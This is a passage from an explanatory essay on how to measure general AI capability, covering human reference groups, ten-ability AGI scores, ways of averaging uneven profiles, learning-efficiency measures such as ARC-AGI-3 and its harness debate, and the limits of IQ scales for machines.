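If one adult in ten can read a balance sheet, a system at the median of that group ($q = 0.5$) does it better than 95% of all adults. No one matches the median skilled person in all of accountancy, radiology, contract law and Japanese translation. If the list of tasks includes many specialist skills, no human has ever met the standard for "Competent AGI", because the scheme uses a different reference person for each task.

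"Levels of AGI" does not apply its comparison consistently. It rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because the system produces better images than most people can draw, but most people cannot draw well. Under the paper's own rule, DALL-E 2 should have been compared with people who have learned to illustrate.

Morris and colleagues also left whoever builds the test to choose the tasks, set the share of them that a system has to pass, and decide whether the humans may use tools. They expected the share to be very high but below 100%, since individual people are also inconsistent and we still call them generally intelligent. On tools, they gave the example of judging whether a self-driving car is safe enough, where they would rather compare it with drivers who have modern safety aids than with drivers who have none.

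"Levels of AGI" places some rival definitions on its scale. Several older ones, including Shane Legg's, are closest to Competent, while the one in OpenAI's charter is closer to Virtuoso. So when two people say "AGI", one may mean performance at the 50th percentile of skilled adults and the other may mean the 99th.

*A Definition of AGI* uses one reference person for every task, a well-educated adult. The standard is meant to cover abilities that educated people frequently have, not the combined expertise of all educated people, which no one person could have. But a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" individual who has mastered everything on the list, which is more than a college degree implies, so a typical graduate might well score lower. Burnell and colleagues cite the paper among existing efforts that lack robust comparisons with human performance. Without such a comparison,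 we can't tell how many educated adults would qualify.

### Does "human level" name a standard at all?

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and cannot define anything. People differ in culture, schooling and access to tools, and nobody has agreed on a list of tasks, a way of combining abilities or a limit on time and resources. Majumdar adds that choosing one representative person would not help, because humans are not general in any formal sense. They do well at the kinds of task their upbringing prepared them for and badly at others, such as arithmetic with very large numbers.

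The best reply comes from Majumdar's own mathematics, which measures a system by its average performance under stated conditions:

$$G_\mu(A;B)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}\big[\Pi(\tau,A;B)\big]$$

Here $A$ is the system, $B$ is its budget of time, computation and tools, $\tau$ is a task drawn from a stated mixture of tasks $\mu$, and $\Pi$ is the score on that task. Once a tester has fixed these, they can give the same tasks and the same budget to a named group of people $H$. "Human level" then becomes an ordinary inequality:

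$$G_\mu(A;B)\;\ge\;\operatorname*{median}_{h\in H}\,G_\mu(h;B)$$

The tester can replace the median with the 90th percentile, or $H$ with practising nurses. Majumdar's objection holds against the phrase on its own, but not against a comparison that names its group. It matters little that humans are not universally competent, because a human-level system only has to be about as broad as people are. An employer needs a sociological comparison before handing work over to a system.

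The limit on resources is harder to set. An hour is a natural limit for a person, but a program can run a thousand copies of itself in that hour. A tester could instead let both sides spend the same amount of money, but the system's score would then improve whenever computing became cheaper.

Majumdar also proves that arbitrarily small changes in the mixture of tasks can make a system lose its AGI status. If scores run from 0 to 100 and a tester replaces 1% of the tasks, the average can move by at most one point, so only a system within a point of the line could lose its status. Slightly rewording every task is more dangerous, because a brittle system may fail many tasks it used to pass. A tester can address the first problem by requiring a margin above the line, and the second by rewording the questions before testing. *A Definition of AGI* already recommends rewording as a defence against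 developers who train on the test.

No computable procedure can certify AGI correctly for every possible system, but testers can still give a system a sample of tasks and report a margin of error, as they do for people.

### Ten abilities at 10% each

After choosing the reference person, a tester must decide which abilities to test and how to combine the scores. *A Definition of AGI* takes its list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of research into which test scores correlate. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities below those. Almost all major IQ tests given one-on-one now follow it to some degree.

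The paper turns this map into ten broad abilities worth 10 points each. A system that earns all 100 points is AGI.

| Ability | Example of a test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
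| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of a person you met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognize a shape after someone has rotated it | 0 | 4 |
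| Auditory processing | Decide whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each ability divides into narrower ones with their own points. In on-the-spot reasoning, induction is worth four points, deduction and working out what other people know are worth two each, and planning and adapting to unstated rules are worth one each. Graders use the best tests available at the time, rather than a fixed exam, to decide whether a system can do each kind of task, so two graders may arrive at different totals.

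The totals show fast progress but a jagged profile, with very high scores on some abilities and low scores on others. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories, because it could not carry what it learned in one conversation into the next.

These results are from 2025, and developers have since replaced both models. In August 2026 the website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed only those two, so we have no official score for the leading systems of December 2026, and the 57% figure should not be read as one. Scores on single abilities can go out of date quickly. On a token-search test in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), where the maximum score is 1, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.00, its predecessor Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.73, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.26.

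The equal weights are a convention too. Hendrycks and colleagues chose them to favor breadth and accept that other weightings could be reasonable. They give speed as many points as reasoning, which suits a general picture of the mind better than it suits, say, a test for future scientists.

### When an average hides a missing ability

Adding up points assumes that a surplus in one ability makes up for a shortage in another. Suppose that one system scores 90 out of 100 on nine abilities and 10 on the tenth, while a rival scores 75 on all ten. There are several standard ways to combine the scores:

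| Combining rule | Calculation for the uneven system | Uneven system | Even system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | $(9\times 90+10)/10$ | 82 | 75 |
| Geometric mean | $(90^9\times 10)^{1/10}$ | about 72 | 75 |
| Harmonic mean | $10/(9/90+1/10)$ | 50 | 75 |
| Minimum | lowest score | 10 | 75 |

The uneven system scores higher by the arithmetic mean and lower by every other rule. If the pass mark is 70, it passes by the first two rules and fails by the last two, so the choice of rule alone can decide which systems pass. The choice of weights can too. If a tester raises the weight of the weak ability from 10% to 30% and splits the rest among the other nine, the uneven system's arithmetic mean falls to 66 and it fails by that rule as well.

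Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system could score 90% overall while scoring zero on memory storage, and that it would then have a kind of amnesia that severely limits what it can do. They recommend publishing the score for every ability alongside the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, would change the total itself. The proposal uses a family of averages that includes all four rules in the table. For scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$,

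$$\text{AGI}_p=\left(\frac{s_1^p+s_2^p+\dots+s_n^p}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

Setting $p=1$ gives the arithmetic mean and $p=-1$ the harmonic mean. As $p$ approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and as $p$ falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the minimum. So a lower $p$ penalizes unevenness more heavily. Fourati first replaces any score of zero with a small constant $\varepsilon$ to keep the formula defined.

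Fourati doesn't choose a single value of $p$. The final measure averages the result over the whole range from $-1$ to 1:

$$\text{AGI}_{\text{AUC}}=\frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1}\text{AGI}_p\,dp$$

A system with equal scores in every ability gets the same overall score at every $p$, but GPT-5's score drops sharply as $p$ falls. Fourati reports 58 for it at $p=1$ (a point above the published total), 50 at $p=0.5$, 16 at $p=0$ and zero at $p=-0.5$, which gives a final score of 24%. GPT-4's final score is 7%.

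The argument for a stricter rule is that abilities depend on one another. People use working memory to reason, and they cannot build on what they learn unless they retain it, so a severe weakness in one ability limits others. A stricter rule also gives developers more credit for fixing such a weakness. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0 to 30 out of 100 and nothing else changed, its arithmetic mean would rise only from 57 to 60. Its geometric mean, calculated with the constant that reproduces Fourati's results, would rise from about 15 to about 54.

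But that jump also exposes a flaw in the geometric mean, which depends heavily on $\varepsilon$ when a profile contains a zero. Nobody has measured $\varepsilon$. With GPT-5's published scores, the geometric mean is about 39 if the zero is treated as one point out of 100, about 15 if it is treated as a ten-thousandth of a point, and about 10 if it is treated as a millionth. No memory test could distinguish these values of $\varepsilon$. The final score of 24% has the same problem, so it is good evidence that GPT-5's profile was very uneven, but not of how far the model was from AGI.

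Fourati also argues that the new scores agree better with difficult reasoning tests. GPT-5's new score of 24% is closer than its old score of 58% to the 10% and 18% that two versions of the model scored on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. GPT-4's new score of 7% is close to its 6% on another hard test. This is weak support because the match depends on how hard the test puzzles are. There is also no reason to expect a score for all ten abilities to equal a score for reasoning.

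Strict rules have a more basic problem because they treat every ability on the list as essential. A person born deaf would score close to zero on most of the auditory tests, so by the minimum rule they would have almost no general intelligence, which is absurd. Someone with severe amnesia can still reason and hold a conversation, though they might be unable to keep a job without help. A strict rule therefore needs a good case for each ability on the list, and for some purposes the case for auditory processing is poor.

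A tester could instead set a separate minimum for each ability. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes "level gates", where a system reaches a level only if it meets that level's threshold in every family of abilities, such as reasoning, memory and tool use. The thresholds can differ between families, so a tester could set a high one for memory and a very low one for hearing.

Gates make measurement error more serious. Suppose a system meets ten gates, but each test has an independent 5% chance of failing it by mistake. The chance that it fails at least one is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. In this proposal, the score for a family is also the system's worst result on any set of tests in that family, so adding tests can lower the score but never raise it. Retesting near misses would help reduce mistaken failures, and choosing the tests in advance would help keep testers from lowering the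 score by adding more.

### Does a notebook count as memory?

Whether a model counts as lacking an ability can depend on which substitutes the tester accepts. Developers often make up for a model's lack of lasting memory by putting everything it needs into a very long input, or by letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long inputs require a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fail on work that requires days or weeks of accumulated context.

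Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, so a model that reliably writes notes and consults them later could get credit for memory. An employer would probably agree, since it makes no difference to the employer how the system remembers a client's instructions. A researcher who wants to know why a system breaks down on long projects needs to test the model's memory both with and without the notes.

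If Hendrycks and colleagues are right that workarounds fail over days or weeks, systems that rely on them should do worse as a project gets longer, even when each step is easy. If the systems don't do worse, the low score for memory storage is less of an obstacle to general intelligence than it seemed in 2025.

### A profile against a human distribution

Burnell and colleagues report where a system falls in the human range on each ability, without combining the abilities. Their list also has ten entries. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these at once.

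The list partly overlaps with that of *A Definition of AGI*. It has separate entries for attention, metacognition and social cognition, but not for speed, because speed depends on hardware and network connections as well as on thinking. A system that answers slowly but can identify when its answers are likely to be wrong would do better on this list than on the other.

The testing has three steps. First, the system does a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that no model has trained on them. They should vary in format and include some that people find easy, since AI systems sometimes fail at those. An independent party should check both the tasks and the results. Second, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should be representative of adults who have completed at least upper secondary education, the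 equivalent of an American high-school diploma. Third, the tester works out what percentage of the sample the system beats on each faculty.

Burnell and colleagues describe three possible results. A system below the human median on any faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real-world work. A system above the median on all ten faculties is likely to do well in many situations. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, although the researchers would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

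Few people are above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be. If every pair had a correlation of 0.45, about the average for ordinary mental tests, and scores followed a bell-shaped curve, roughly one in 13 would be. The middle profile therefore describes an unusually well-rounded person, and a tester who wants to match the typical adult should expect that adult to have a few weak spots.

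Percentiles can also mislead when people's scores are close together. If nearly every adult scores between 98 and 100 on a task such as copying a short text, a system that scores 97 ranks below nearly all of them even though its work is almost as good. A profile should therefore show the raw scores next to the percentiles.

Burnell and colleagues have not yet applied their framework to a real system, and the profiles they published in March 2026 are hypothetical. They judged that existing benchmarks left large gaps in attention, metacognition, learning and social cognition, and that many of the good benchmarks were public and so might already be in the training data. Their framework has a much better human baseline than the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, but it has no results yet.

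### Is one number enough after all?

A single score would lose very little information if AI systems that are good at one thing were reliably good at everything else. Krakauer's finding that one factor explains 90% of the variance in model scores seems to suggest that they are. The full data covered 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but more than half of the possible scores were missing, so the 90% figure comes only from models with scores on all five core benchmarks: general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, short programming tasks and graduate-level science.

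To remove the effect of general progress over time, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and kept only each model's distance above or below that line. One factor still explained 77% of the remaining variation. So models that score well for their release date on one of these benchmarks tend to do so on the others.

Krakauer then argues that this general factor has been weakening as developers specialize. The paper's title announces a fall, but the evidence for one is thin. On four of the benchmarks, the factor explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the following six months, and 64% among those released after that. The last figure comes from only four models, and with so few, the leading factor must explain at least a third of the variance even if the tests have nothing in common. Krakauer accepts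 that the change is not statistically confirmed. When Krakauer added the models one at a time in order of release, the factor's share stayed above 90%.

After removing the general factor, Krakauer found that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of $-0.24$, and took this as a sign of underlying specialization. But all five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the factor, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's own average. Each model's remaining scores must then sum to about zero, and with five tests this alone forces an average correlation of about $-1/4$. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics correlated positively with graduate science, and school mathematics with programming.

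A factor that explains 90% of the variance is compatible with GPT-5's jagged profile because the two studies measure different things. Krakauer's five tests all involve text-based academic or programming problems, and none of them tests hearing or memory from one day to the next. Factor analysis also detects only differences between models, so if every model scores zero on long-term memory, the analysis can't reveal the missing ability. A strong general factor shows that models that do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the others, but they may still lack abilities that people have.

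### When to use a profile

A single number works well for ranking many similar models on similar tests, or for tracking one developer's progress from version to version. Krakauer's results suggest that it loses little information in those cases. A single number is also easier to put in a headline or a contract, which is one reason people keep asking for it.

A profile is better than an average whenever one weakness could ruin the result. For example, a company that wants an AI bookkeeper needs accurate arithmetic, careful reading and a reliable memory for last week's corrections, but not musical judgment. If it relied on an average over ten abilities, it could approve a system that forgets every correction, or reject a good one for poor musical judgment. The company should instead set a minimum for each ability the job requires and ignore the rest.

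A government that wants to know whether general intelligence has arrived cannot ignore the other abilities, because it is asking about breadth. It could publish the full profile of scores along with a simple rule, such as requiring a system to reach the median of a representative adult sample on at least nine of ten abilities and at least the 20th percentile on the other. Those figures are arbitrary, but anyone could check whether a system met them. The government should announce the sample, the tasks, the permitted tools and the rule before testing begins, because someone who has already seen the scores can often find a way to weight and average the ten abilities so that their preferred system passes.

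## Testing how efficiently a system learns

A profile of scores records what a system can do when tested, but not how it acquired those abilities. Some researchers think how it acquired them matters more, because they see intelligence as the ability to acquire new skills and existing skills as only the result.

A person's skill is usually evidence that they can learn. Nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it well must have learned it, and can probably learn other things too. Chollet (2019) points out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that we cannot draw the same conclusion about a machine. If an engineer works out how to solve one kind of IQ question and writes the method into a program, the program will answer such questions correctly without having worked out the method itself.

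### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

The best-known formula for general intelligence comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They start from the idea that an intelligent agent can achieve goals in many different environments, and define its universal intelligence as

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, meaning whatever chooses the actions.
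- $\mu$ is an environment, which takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. A game of chess is one example.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- $V_\mu^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
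- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about a millionth. The chess computer Deep Blue earns high rewards in one fairly complex environment and low rewards nearly everywhere else, so its universal intelligence is very low.

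Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. After 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10. A complicated polynomial also fits those numbers and gives 58 as the next one, but an intelligent person chooses the simple rule. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports using a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. One awkward consequence of the weights is that the ability to run a hospital would add almost nothing to an agent's score, because a program that described a working hospital would be extremely long.

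Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because Kolmogorov complexity is not computable. To prove that a program is the shortest description of an environment, we would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those may still be running, and we have no general way to tell whether they will ever finish. A tester can only approximate the score, by sampling environments and using a measure of complexity that also counts running time. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, set out to build a practical test of this kind.

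The formula also ignores how an agent gets its results, so a huge table of precomputed answers would score as well as a learner that behaved the same way. Legg and Hutter accept this, writing that they "simply do not care whether the agent is efficient".

### Chollet's measure of learning

Chollet does care, because he thinks developers can give a system skill by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying enormous amounts of practice. For example, a program could store millions of situations from a video game, each with a good move. In a new situation, it would find the most similar stored one and copy the move. With enough stored situations, it could play any video game well, but it would have very little ability to deal with anything new.

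His real example is OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of practice. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players below champion level found reliable ways to beat it within days. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it knows and experiences into new skills:

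$$I=\operatorname*{Avg}_{T\in\text{scope}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T\sum_{C}P_C\cdot\frac{GD}{P+E}\right]$$

The average is over the tasks $T$ in a chosen range. For each task, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill required and $\omega_T$ is the value we place on reaching it. $C$ is a course of training that gets the system to that level, and $P_C$ is the probability of that course. $GD$, the generalization difficulty, is high when the simplest method that worked in training is a poor guide to the test. In the denominator, $P$ stands for priors, the relevant information the system had at the start, and $E$ stands for experience, the relevant new information it received during training.

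Suppose two systems start with priors of 0.2 and reach the same skill on equally difficult tasks. If the first needs experience of 0.2 and the second needs 0.6, their denominators are 0.4 and 0.8, so the first scores twice as high.

This formula is not computable either, since it also measures information by the length of the shortest program. Chollet offers it as a guide for designing tests, not as the only valid definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that intelligence in the everyday sense is just efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it.

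Chollet also rejects universality as a goal for intelligence tests. People are good at finding a short route through a few dozen points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb. He argues that human intelligence is suited to human problems, so a fair test should use those problems and assume only the knowledge that all people share.

### From ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-3

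Chollet's paper came with such a test, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, before and after some change. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people take about 30 seconds on average to solve one of these puzzles, and about 300 seconds for one from ARC-AGI-2, a harder version released in 2025.

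*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that AI scores on the first version stayed below 20% until 2024. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 98.5% on the first version and 95.0% on the second.

Some of that progress may have come from practice. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on them. ARC Prize found evidence of this in Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, with a prompt that mentioned neither the test nor any colors, yet in its reasoning it matched the numbers to the colors the test uses for them.

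ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. ARC Prize keeps 110 of them private and deliberately made those different from the 25 public ones. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The first level is easy and introduces the basic moves, and later levels combine everything the player has learned.

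The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Players need only basic ideas, such as that objects persist, that things can fall or bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. ARC Prize designed the test to fit its definition of AGI, which is a system that can learn every skill people can, just as efficiently.

### The human baseline and the score

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public at a center in San Francisco. They had no special training, and each had one attempt at a game they had never seen. A session lasted 90 minutes and paid about $130, plus $5 for each game solved. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

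ARC Prize's statement that people can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. Participants finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game solved it, but only two of the twelve who tried another did.

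The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* compares this number, $h$, with the number of actions the AI took, $a$:

$$\text{level score}=\min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

Suppose five people complete a level in 14, 18, 20, 26 and 41 actions. The baseline is 20. An AI that takes 25 actions scores $(20/25)^2$, or 64%, and one that takes 40 scores 25%. An AI that finishes in 10 would score 400%, but the score for a level is capped at 115%. The score for the whole game gives more weight to later levels and cannot exceed 100%.

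The baseline leaves out everyone who got stuck. The forum commenter momom2 objects that this guarantees high human scores, while squaring the ratio further lowers the score of an AI that is slightly worse and the cap hides when an AI is much better. The first objection is fair if someone reads 100% as an average person's score, because including the people who got stuck would set a lower standard.

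### From under 1% to 99.9%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, with 0.5%. Two newer models did no better that spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

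OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed in September, scoring 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the one that preserves its reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that in a slightly lower-scoring run with the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. On average it used 51.7% fewer actions per level.

Once a leading model works out the rules of a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people, even in games they eventually solved. Astra kept notes in its own compact code on where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next.

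### The model or the model with its harness?

The standard harness carries forward only the notes a model writes. The other harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations to fit the context window. The table shows how this changed Astra's results at different reasoning settings.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Reasoning preserved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
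| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Preserving the reasoning made more difference than any increase in effort, and it also made the test cheaper. Comparing two models therefore requires using the same harness for both. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports set Astra's 99.9% beside the 7.8% that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the standard harness. Astra's score on that harness was 62.7%, which is still a huge improvement.

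The argument for judging the model alone is that a harness can contain its designer's intelligence. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one other game, but stayed at 0% on another. ARC Prize put as much human intelligence as possible into a harness listed on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, and that harness scored 95.3% on the public games. Using a minimal harness prevents the designer's intelligence from raising the score and treats every developer's model alike.

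OpenAI argued for judging the whole system in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026). The two settings preserve reasoning and condense old material. Any customer can turn them on, so a test without them underestimates what customers can get. Using them also makes the comparison with people fairer. A human player remembers at move 50 what they were thinking at move 49, so a model that loses its reasoning after every move has a handicap that no human participant had.

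The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet responded by allowing general settings available to all users and excluding any harness built for the test or containing knowledge of its format. That rule is sensible for deciding whether a system learns like a person, and it makes 99.9% the relevant score. The standard harness is still useful for comparing models under identical conditions, and ARC Prize now publishes both scores. Neither is enough for a safety test, because someone who wants to misuse a model can build whatever harness works best.

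### Actions, money and energy

Counting actions measures how much experience a player needed, but not how much thinking. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that the ARC-AGI-3 score does not count internal computation. A model could consider thousands of possible moves before making one, and only the move it made would count toward its score.

People cost much less than Astra. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its participants about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. People often failed, so cost per solved game is a better measure. At the 42% success rate on the public games, each solved game cost about $35 including the bonus, roughly a tenth of Astra's cost per game. Whether people or AI systems cost less depends on the test and can change quickly. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports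 that GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% on the older puzzles for $1.90 per puzzle, when people received $5 per puzzle plus an attendance fee.

The gap in energy is probably much larger. ARC Prize assumes that a brain uses 20 watts, or 0.03 kilowatt-hours in a 90-minute session. At $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, that energy would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game. This isn't directly comparable with Astra's $342, because the price of using a model also covers chips, buildings and profit. But if electricity accounted for only 1% of the price, Astra would still have used about 5,000 times as much energy per game as a human brain.

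Some researchers want to include the resources used in learning in the definition of intelligence. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) proposes dividing the useful structure a system gains by the energy it dissipates while learning, which gives a figure in bits per joule. *A Matter of Time* (2026) divides the skill gained by the sum of the data, energy, development and time used. Adding these together requires an exchange rate, such as how many joules are worth an hour, and a different rate could reverse the ranking of two systems. Reporting each resource separately is more informative. A company paying for the work will care most about money, while someone sending a robot into a mine may care most about the number of actions, since any action could destroy the robot.

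### What the Astra result leaves open

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, although others have cited the score to claim that it is. ARC Prize notes that the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* similarly warns that the whole ARC series may measure a talent for one kind of puzzle more than general intelligence. ARC Prize had written earlier that there would be no AGI as long as a wide gap remained between people and machines on such games. Astra has closed that gap, which by ARC Prize's standard is necessary for AGI but may not be sufficient.

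A different objection is that Astra was never an efficient learner. Its training included far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and the ARC-AGI-3 score counts none of it. In terms of Chollet's formula, the test measures experience but leaves out priors. If we counted the training, Astra might appear to have needed a vast amount of study to do well on the test.

Chollet's formula only partly supports this objection, because it counts only information relevant to the task. A model's knowledge of contract law doesn't count against it when it learns a maze game. Adults also come to the test with decades of experience and whatever evolution built into their brains. So the objection depends on how closely Astra's training resembled the games. Developers have had public examples since July 2025, when ARC Prize released a preview, and could have trained on imitations of them. OpenAI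 states that its two harness settings do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but that statement doesn't cover the training data.

The objection also depends on what we call the learner. The finished model learns these games with fewer actions than most people who complete them, but the whole process that turned an untrained network into Astra needed vastly more data than a child does. An employer who wants to teach a system a new procedure needs to know only about the finished model, while a scientist who wants to know whether machines can learn as efficiently as people has to count the training as well. A developer could find out how much practice contributed by building two models that differ only in whether their training data included puzzles and games of this kind, then testing both on the private games. If the model without them did much worse, practice accounted for a large part of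 the score.

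## Measuring ability above the best humans

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, so a better model would have almost no room to score higher. Psychologists call this a ceiling effect, which occurs when a test is too easy to separate the strongest test-takers. IQ tests also have a ceiling, close to the scores that people associate with genius.

### Where IQ scores run out

A modern IQ score is a rank expressed as a distance from the average. The publisher first gives the test to a norming sample, a group of people who represent the population, and then converts each result with the formula

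$$\text{IQ}=100+15z$$

Here $z$ is the number of standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) between the result and the average, positive if the result is above average and negative if below. If scores follow a bell-shaped curve, an IQ of 160 is four standard deviations above average, and about one person in 31,600 reaches it. A norming sample of 2,200 would contain 0.07 such people on average, so the publisher would need about 14 samples of that size to expect to find one.

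The top scorer in a sample of 2,200 has an IQ of about 150. If the publisher splits that sample into 11 age groups of 200 and compares people only within their group, the top scorer in each has an IQ of about 139. Anyone who awards a score of 160 is assuming that scores keep following the bell curve well above the range of the people tested.

How rare an IQ of 170 is depends on how IQ is calculated. With Terman's mental-age formula, 77 of the children he studied scored 170 or more. On the modern scale, only about one person in 650,000 scores that high, so a search through 168,000 children would probably find none. Terman and Cox's IQ estimates for eminent people also use the older scale.

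The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth avoided the ceiling by giving 12-year-olds an exam meant for older students. This method doesn't work for the most able adults, because there is no older group whose exam would be hard enough for them. IQ expresses a person's rank in a population, so if psychologists tested all eight billion people alive, the top scorer would have an IQ of about 195. An AI with an "IQ of 250" would have a rank so rare that no population is large enough to include it.

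### An IQ score for a machine

If a chatbot scores 140 on an IQ test, the tester should first check whether it had seen the questions. Publishers reuse IQ questions for years, and copies circulate online, so the tester needs new, private ones.

New questions don't help if the test measures something different in a machine. When people repeat a string of digits read aloud to them, their scores depend on working memory. A language model can copy the digits from its input, so a perfect score is poor evidence that it can keep track of the steps in a long argument, although in people the two abilities tend to go together.

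A comparison between people and machines requires what psychologists call measurement invariance, which means that the items measure the same thing in both groups. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues against using human tests on AI, explains how to check for it. In a standard model, the score $x_i$ on item $i$ is

$$x_i=\tau_i+\lambda_i\eta+\varepsilon_i$$

where $\eta$ is the quality the test is meant to measure, $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the item depends on it, $\tau_i$ is a baseline, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. The tester estimates these parameters separately for people and for language models. If they differ significantly, the same score can represent different amounts of $\eta$, and comparing the two groups is a mistake. The paper demonstrates such a failure with a personality test.

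*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) adds checks that need no human group. It rewords prompts and reverses the order of the answer options to see whether a model's answers stay consistent, then compares the test scores with the model's behavior in realistic tasks. Its tests cover sexism, racism and morality. Neither paper uses an intelligence test as its example, so together they give a reason to doubt AI IQ scores and a way to check them, but they don't prove that IQ items fail. Until someone runs these checks on IQ items, an AI's IQ is only the number of right answers, converted to a score with a table made for people.

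### Item response theory

Some scales need no norming sample. Item response theory, which researchers developed for educational testing, estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together, using only the record of who answered what correctly. In a common version, the probability of a right answer is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

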